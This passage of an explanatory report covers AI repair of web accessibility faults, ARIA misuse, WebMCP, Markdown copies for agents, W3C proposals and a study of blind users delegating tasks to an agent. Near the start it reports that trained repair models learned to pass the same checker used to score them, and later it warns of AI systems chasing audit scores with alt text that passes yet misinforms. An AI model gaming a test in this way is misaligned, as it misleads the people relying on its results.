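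These results probably overstate how well the method works. The same IBM checker guided the annotator, supplied the reports and scored the output, so the models learned to pass the test used to score them. The pages were also much simpler than typical home pages, with about a tenth as many errors. The evidence on whether repairs preserve a page's appearance is mixed. Zheng and colleagues write that their method keeps 90% "structural accuracy" (the share of repaired pages that look nearly the same as the hand-corrected ones), but their results table gives about 2%. When 30 people compared repaired pages with the originals, they chose the trained model's version as the most faithful in half of their answers, GPT-5's in 31% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 19%.

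A model without special training left more faults. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.5 to repair 308 HTML files. Violations fell from 3.98 to about 1.7 per file, but only about a quarter of the files ended with none, and about 30% of the repairs changed the page's structure. Some repairs added new faults, such as duplicate identifiers or `aria-hidden` on a container with working controls inside. An agent that reads the accessibility tree could then lose access to a button it could use before the repair.

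Retrying rarely helped here. About 67% of files passed validation on the first attempt and 2% on the second, while 31% failed all three. The retries raised the cost by 52%. Oyelayo and colleagues suggest that their feedback to the model was too general. The models in *WebAccessVL*, by contrast, had learned to work from reports that named each fault and its location.

### Measuring harm on live sites

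Wanscher and colleagues also tested whether repair damages good pages, which most repair studies don't do. They built a browser extension that sends a page's style rules to a small language model on the user's computer and adds the model's new rules to the page. They tried six models on ten live sites with many faults, including Temu and Ryanair, and ten with good reputations for accessibility, including GOV.UK and Wikipedia. One person scored each page on 18 measures before and after the repair.

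One model never produced usable style rules. The other five gave these results:

| Sites | Trials | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with many faults | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Ten with good accessibility | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 20 |

The models often enlarged text or increased line spacing successfully, because one broad rule can do either for a whole page. They did badly on contrast because they received only the text of the style rules and had to predict which colours would appear together on the screen. The results have little bearing on agents that read the accessibility tree, because style rules rarely supply missing names or roles. The models were small and fairly old, so stronger ones might do better.

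Wanscher and colleagues then built a verification loop that accepts a change only if the number of faults falls and no new type of fault appears. On 42 test pages, the loop's checker found all 57 planted faults, and the loop rejected all 126 deliberately harmful changes. Given correct repairs, the loop fixed all 30 faulty pages. They haven't yet reported results for repairs written by real models, and the loop can only prevent damage that its checker detects.

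Some companies sell a simpler product called an overlay, a script meant to repair a page after it loads. HTTP Archive found such tools on about 2% of desktop sites and names AudioEye among the main providers. The European Disability Forum has warned that overlays can interfere with people's own assistive technology. Overlays also wouldn't help a search agent whose fetch tool doesn't run scripts, because the tool would receive the unrepaired HTML.

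### Alt text that passes and misinforms

A checker can confirm that an image has alt text but usually can't confirm that the text is right. Suppose a repair model describes the clinic's photo in one of these ways:

| Generated alt text | Rule-based check | Use to someone asking about Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| "Notice on a glass door" | Pass | None |
| "Open Saturday 9–5", when the notice says 9–1 | Pass | Harmful |
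| "Open Saturday 9–1" | Pass | Correct answer |

Alt text that gives the wrong hours for a clinic is worse than no alt text, because a person using a screen reader could arrive to find the clinic closed, and an agent could pass the wrong hours on to its user.

Zheng and colleagues also scored generated alt text with CLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption matches a picture. This would catch a caption about a dog under a photo of a door, but would probably miss a single wrong digit. CLIP also can't determine what an image is for, so "Calendar icon" could score well even in a link that should be named "Book an appointment".

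A person who knows the page can correct such mistakes quickly. The publishing system Drupal, for example, can suggest AI-written alt text for the author to edit before publication. This review takes longer than a fully automatic repair, but it is worth the time for prices, dates and opening hours.

### Does the page still work afterwards?

None of these repair studies tested whether agents completed more tasks on the repaired pages. The before-and-after tests by AudioEye and by Elnaffar and Rashidi did measure task success, but neither shows what an automatic repair system would achieve.

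Huq and colleagues came closest by testing whether their websites still worked. They had the coding agents rebuild 24 of the sites using a Skill, a file of instructions for auditing and fixing accessibility. The average accessibility score rose from 88.06 to 92.13 out of 100, but the share of functional tests passed fell from 97.4% to 78.4%. In several runs, the agents also wrote longer ARIA labels that no longer contained the visible words.

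A narrower Skill with scripts for checking contrast did less damage, lowering the functional pass rate only to 94.3% while raising the accessibility score to 92.56. Each site was a fresh build, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the larger drop shows why counting violations isn't enough. A browser agent could find a clear name on every button of a repaired site and still fail because one button no longer worked.

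## Is a page that suits screen readers also a page that suits AI agents?

A page that suits screen readers partly suits AI agents too. Screen readers and agents that read the accessibility tree both need every control to have a correct role and name, so one repair can help both. But disabled people also need things that make little difference to most agents, such as a page that works from the keyboard. A search agent, in turn, can need things that WCAG doesn't require. Site owners must therefore choose between improving the page everybody uses and adding something separate for machines. Browser makers, AI companies and accessibility specialists disagree about which is better.

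| Feature | Disabled people | Search agent that fetches text | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and roles of controls | Essential with a screen reader or voice control | Little use, since it can't click | Essential if it reads the accessibility tree, less so with screenshots |
| Headings | Let screen reader users jump between sections | Survive conversion to Markdown and identify each part | Some help |
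| Alt text | Stands in for the image | Helps if the tool keeps it | Names images and image links |
| Keyboard operation | Essential for people who can't use a mouse | No effect | Rarely needed, since most agents click |
| Colour contrast | Essential for many people with low vision | No effect | Matters only in screenshots |
| Structured data | No direct benefit | Helps search engines, but some fetch tools delete it | Little evidence either way |
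| Content in the first HTML file | Little effect, because screen readers get the page after its scripts run | Essential if the tool doesn't run scripts | Little effect, because the browser runs scripts |
| Short page | Less to listen to, though headings let people skip | Less risk of truncation | Fewer tokens at each step |

Screen readers and AI agents share more needs than the keyboard row suggests. Replacing the clinic's `<div>` date picker with a real date field makes it work from the keyboard, which an agent may never use, but also gives it a role in the accessibility tree. Both also need clear link names. A screen reader user who lists a page's links may hear "Read more" ten times, and an agent that reads the accessibility tree receives the same ten identical names. In *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?*, Cerovac (2026) argues that links and buttons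 should have names that make sense in context by default. WCAG's strictest rule on this, that a link's text alone must explain its purpose, applies only at level AAA.

### Accessible pages that a fetch tool can't read

Suppose the clinic repairs everything. It types out its opening hours, labels its buttons and installs a proper date field, but its developer builds the whole page with JavaScript. The body of the first HTML file contains only this:

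```html
<div id="app"></div>
<script src="clinic.js"></script>
```

A page that loads its content with scripts can meet every WCAG criterion, because WCAG allows scripts and applies to the page as people use it. A blind visitor can read the opening hours and book an appointment on such a page, but a fetch tool that doesn't run scripts gets an empty container.

The clinic could just as easily build a site that suits agents but not screen readers. It could leave its page as it was and publish a file called `clinic.json` with its hours, prices and free appointments. An agent that found the file could answer almost any question about the clinic. A blind visitor would still find a photo with no alt text and a date picker that doesn't work from the keyboard, and would have no reason to know the file existed.

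The agent-ready version of the shop that Elnaffar and Rashidi tested mixed both kinds of repair. It had more ARIA labels, which can help people too, but it also put product names, identifiers and stock levels into custom `data-*` attributes, which scripts can read but screen readers ignore. An owner who copied only the second change could make the shop easier for agents to use without helping disabled customers.

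### Adding ARIA for agents

OpenAI's advice for its Atlas browser started much of the current argument. OpenAI told developers to make their sites work better with ChatGPT's agent by "adding descriptive roles, labels, and states to interactive elements". On its face, this gives businesses a commercial reason to do what screen reader users have wanted for years.

The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli, in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, expects it to do harm. People who work in search engine optimisation, which means changing pages so that they rank higher in search results, have filled alt text with keywords for decades. Roselli predicts that they will do the same to every ARIA attribute that accepts words, and has already seen keywords in `aria-label`. On the clinic's page, the result might look like this:

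```html
<button aria-label="Book cheap same-day doctor best clinic near me">Book</button>
```

Sighted visitors see "Book", but screen reader users hear the whole string every time they reach the button. An automated checker would probably pass the label, because the button has a name that contains the visible word. Unlike the misleading labels in Merj's test, this label wouldn't send anybody to the wrong control, but it would make the page tiresome to use.

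There is some evidence that this has begun. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) publicly records a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which examines proposed web features. At a June meeting, group member Matthew Atkinson reported that people were already putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes. Neither Atkinson nor Roselli gives a count, so it's unclear how common the practice is.

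Steve Faulkner makes a different criticism in HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first*. Someone reading OpenAI's advice could assume that ChatGPT doesn't recognise ordinary HTML elements, and Faulkner found no guidance from the company on using them. He then asked ChatGPT how to write HTML for Atlas and thought its answer much better than the official advice. A plain `<button>Book appointment</button>` needs no ARIA and gives sighted visitors, screen reader users and agents the same words. OpenAI did tell developers to follow W3C's best practices for ARIA, which also put native HTML first, but a developer in a hurry could easily take the advice to mean adding more labels.

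Page owners can still stuff keywords into native HTML. But when machines rely on the visible text, customers see those keywords too, which should discourage the worst stuffing.

### Google's audit for agents

In May 2026, Google documented an audit for agentic browsing in Lighthouse, its page-testing tool. Google says the audit can help developers verify that a page has a complete accessibility tree. Cerovac read the audit's source code and found 33 rules, all of which Lighthouse also uses in its ordinary accessibility audit. Most check that controls have names or that developers have used ARIA correctly.

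The list doesn't include heading order, colour contrast or alt text for ordinary images, although low-contrast text and missing alt text are the two most common faults in WebAIM's survey. On the clinic's page, the audit would flag the nameless calendar button but miss the photo of the opening hours. These omissions are sensible in a test of whether agents can operate a page, but they mean that a perfect score doesn't prove the page is accessible.

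Cerovac worries most that people will chase the score, perhaps by asking an AI system to raise it to 100. In one of his examples, a picture in an appliance manual is marked "110VAC", but its alt text reads "230VAC". An automatic checker passes the image, and a person who relies on the alt text could destroy the appliance.

### WebMCP

WebMCP is a proposed browser interface that lets a site offer named functions for an agent to call, instead of controls to click. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) describes it as joint work by Microsoft and Google in a W3C group. WebMCP takes its name, but only some of its ideas, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which is not a W3C standard, defines a tool as a JavaScript function with a description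 in ordinary language and a structured list of inputs.

A tool for the clinic might have these parts:

```
name:         findAppointments
description:  Lists free appointments at the clinic on one day
input:        date (year-month-day)
```

When the page opens, its script registers the tool with the browser, which passes the tool's description to the agent. The agent calls `findAppointments` with the date 2026-12-12 and receives a list of times. A second tool could make the booking. The agent never has to open the calendar, so it doesn't matter to the agent that the date picker is a `<div>`.

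Developers can write WebMCP tools in JavaScript (the imperative version) or add attributes to an existing HTML form so that the browser makes a tool from it (the declarative version). Google (2026) presents WebMCP as a progressive enhancement, meaning an addition to a page that already works without it.

Supporters of WebMCP argue that clicking through pages is slow and wasteful even when developers label them well. In August 2026, Google's Dominic Farolino told the W3C reviewers that independent tests had found WebMCP "3-8x cheaper" in tokens and "4-5x faster" than operating the page. Idan Levin, whose company published its own benchmark, reported similar savings. He explained that better labels make a page easier to understand, but the agent still has to read it, act, wait for it to change and read it again, and one function call replaces much of that loop.

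These figures compare WebMCP with agents that operate pages, but the reviewers' record doesn't show how well built those pages were. Some of the saving might also come from better HTML. Levin has a commercial interest too.

Shopify's experience makes a stronger case for the imperative version. Yoav Weiss, who deploys WebMCP on Shopify storefronts, listed tools for searching a catalogue, managing orders, showing one variant of a product and searching a shop's policies. He doubts that HTML could define elements in advance for everything developers want to offer. Farolino added that developers in Chrome's trial had registered imperative tools about 172 million times, compared with about 20,000 times for declarative ones. But a page can register its tools every time someone opens it, so a few large platforms could account for most of the difference.

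### WebKit's objection

The WebKit team, which develops the engine in Apple's Safari browser, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the main argument, by Mike Wyrzykowski. He argues that if an agent has trouble using a site, the page's markup is missing something that developers should add in HTML and ARIA, where it also helps people. He considers an agent acting for a user to be "in effect, assistive technology", so it should operate the site as the user would, and the site shouldn't treat it differently.

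WebKit also doubts that tools would be as reliable as promised. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes its point that an agent still chooses a tool by reading its name and description, and nothing guarantees that these match what the tool does. ARIA labels have the same weakness, as Merj's Save and Cancel buttons showed, but somebody can compare a button's label with its visible words. Users see a tool's description only if the agent or browser shows it to them.

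WebMCP's documents are inconsistent about whether it is meant for assistive technologies. The specification lists them among the software that can call tools, but WebKit quotes the proposal as saying that WebMCP "is not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology". Andrew Nolan, who co-wrote the proposal, told the W3C reviewers that other technologies could use the interface but weren't necessarily its focus.

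Farolino effectively answers one part of WebKit's case. He says Mac applications have a good reputation for accessibility, yet Apple's own assistant, Siri, controls them only through App Intents, a set of functions that each application's developer declares. Siri therefore uses something close to imperative WebMCP, which shows that good labels may not be enough for an agent. However, web developers could still write the tools and neglect the labels.

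The W3C TAG has not finished reviewing WebMCP. In interim comments on 26 October, the group accepted that agents can be slow, brittle and expensive and that WebMCP addresses these problems. It also warned that tools might describe functions that people and screen readers can't reach, and that sites might eventually stop working for people who use ordinary controls. Some members want the declarative version fully worked out first, and the group had reached no consensus.

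Gustafson, in *Improvements to the Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, proposes a compromise. Developers would write labels and descriptions for people, and the browser would build the agent's version from them. If an agent needed more detail, the developer could add a narrow override. The clinic already has most of what this requires if it uses a standard field:

```html
<label>Appointment date <input type="date" min="2026-12-07"></label>
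```

The browser could turn this into a tool with an input called "Appointment date", which accepts only dates from 7 December onwards. The same `min` attribute stops a person from choosing a date in the past. In the W3C discussions, reviewer Marcos Cáceres criticised a WebMCP demonstration for putting such limits in text for the model instead of in the HTML.

The compromise works well for bookings, searches and other form-like tasks. It would help less with a photo editor, where a user might ask an agent to add an overlay to a picture. Many everyday tasks on websites involve forms, so starting with Gustafson's approach would lose little on those tasks and would reward owners for fixing the page itself.

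### Markdown copies and llms.txt

A simpler way to serve agents is to publish a plain copy of each page in Markdown. Some sites also publish `llms.txt`, a text file for language models that lists what the site contains and where to find it. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a W3C discussion paper, says that agents currently prefer lightly formatted text and structured data because ordinary HTML uses too many tokens and causes extraction errors. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's fetch test, for example, the Markdown copy of the short documentation page was less than a quarter as long as the original.

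Manic (2026, *The Text-Only Version Of Your Website Strips Out The Wrong Layer*) objects that these copies drop the actions an agent needs. A Markdown copy of the clinic's page could keep the correct hours and prices, but its date field would become a line of text. That wouldn't affect a search agent, but a browser agent would have to return to the original page to book an appointment.

How much this matters depends on what agents are trying to do. Le Hegaret cites June 2026 figures from HUMAN Security, a company that monitors web traffic, showing that about 79% of agent visits landed on product and search pages and only 2.3% on checkout and payment pages. This suggests that many agents mainly read, which favours Markdown. But agents may also need filters and menus on product pages, and some may fail before they reach the checkout.

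Others object that these copies are made for AI rather than for people. Holwerda (2026), in *The web is being made accessible for AI, not people*, quotes Frank Elavsky on the documentation of Svelte, a web development framework, which offers a plain-text version for AI. Elavsky points out that blind and low-vision people have spent decades asking for short, structured text versions of complicated content, mostly without success. A public Markdown file could help some of them too, if the site linked to it somewhere easy to find, but it couldn't replace an accessible page because it leaves out controls that people need.

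*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and proposes a new markup language for agents. Sites would at first publish this markup beside their human pages, then gradually move to an agent-first standard. Agents would avoid the menus and styling that take up space in a fetched page, but every publisher would have to keep two versions consistent.

### W3C's discussion paper

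W3C published the paper by Le Hegaret, its vice-president for technical strategy, on 21 October 2026, ahead of its annual technical meeting. The paper sets out the strategy team's view to get comments. It is neither a standard nor an agreed position of W3C's members.

According to Le Hegaret, many people expected a year ago that agents would bypass browsers and connect directly to companies' services. He now thinks such connections are unlikely ever to be as numerous as websites. Browsers already handle logins and security, and they let a person step in. If he is right, most agents will keep using the same pages as people, so the quality of those pages will still matter.

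*W3C's AI Era Paper* (Accessibility.build, 2026) describes the W3C paper's proposals that affect disabled people. The W3C paper's nine-point declaration includes "Accessibility for people comes first" and a rejection of AI-only channels that replace the human web. Under the proposals, W3C's ARIA group would write guidance against misusing ARIA for agents, including by putting prompts in `aria-label`. Each group whose technology agents already use would list what agents require to work dependably and, separately, the protections and controls people require. If the lists conflict, people's requirements would take priority.

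That principle supports Roselli on ARIA but doesn't settle the argument over WebMCP. A tool offered alongside a form might in practice replace the form if it is broken, but not if it works. The paper proposes a new Agentic Web Working Group to work out how WebMCP, HTML and ARIA should fit together. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, notes that the group's draft charter lists W3C's ARIA and accessibility architecture groups among those it should coordinate with. Flanagan thinks commercial interest in agents could help accessibility, harm it or have little effect on it.

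Accessibility.build criticises the paper for discussing consent, payments and the handover from agent to person without considering disabled users. Suppose an agent fills in the clinic's form and then asks a blind patient to check the details and pay. If the payment fields have no labels, the patient can't safely do either.

### Could agents make accessible pages unnecessary?

Agents can already give some people access that they haven't had from websites. Osman reports that Léonie Watson, who chairs W3C's board and uses a screen reader, could use an AI shopping assistant to search for clothes, ask about them, narrow the choice by feature and add items to her basket by voice. Osman says this is almost the only way Watson has been able to shop for clothes independently. If an agent could do this on any site, owners might conclude that they no longer needed to repair their pages.

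*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of that idea so far, although it covers desktop programs rather than websites. Eight blind people used an agent called OLLA, which ran on GPT-5, on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly ordinary requests such as inserting a table in Word. Four people later judged the results.

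| Result with GPT-5 | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 661 | 52.5% |
| Partly completed | 431 | 34.3% |
| Failed | 166 | 13.2% |

The researchers reran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5% of them. GPT-5 is now well behind the strongest models, so current agents would probably do better. However, the success rate covers only tasks that participants were willing to delegate. Some avoided tasks that involved banking or passwords, and some stopped trying kinds of task that had failed before.

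In the cases it only partly completed, GPT-5 had finished an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before something went wrong. In one case, an agent created a new sheet in Excel, didn't recognise that it had finished and kept adding more. In another, an agent asked to save a Word file as a PDF found the right option but never pressed the final Save button. Somebody has to notice and correct such mistakes, and a blind person can do that only if the program works with a screen reader.

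OLLA itself also relied on accessibility information. At each step, the model received a screenshot and a tree of the program's controls, with their names and roles, and OLLA acted through Windows' accessibility interface. Even so, about a quarter of GPT-5's unsuccessful commands involved actions that didn't match the interface, such as choosing a control that wasn't there. The study didn't test the effect of worse labels, but it gives no reason to think such an agent could do without labels.

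Participants also did not want an agent to do everything. They asked for help understanding a dialog box, finding a hidden control or learning steps they could later do themselves. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." Another wanted the agent to ask before clicking anything important. A person who fills in a form after an agent explains it must still be able to operate the form.

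Higher success rates would reduce this problem but not remove it. Participants gave an average of about 157 commands each over the three weeks, so an agent that completed 95% of them would still have left each person with about eight tasks to finish or undo by hand.
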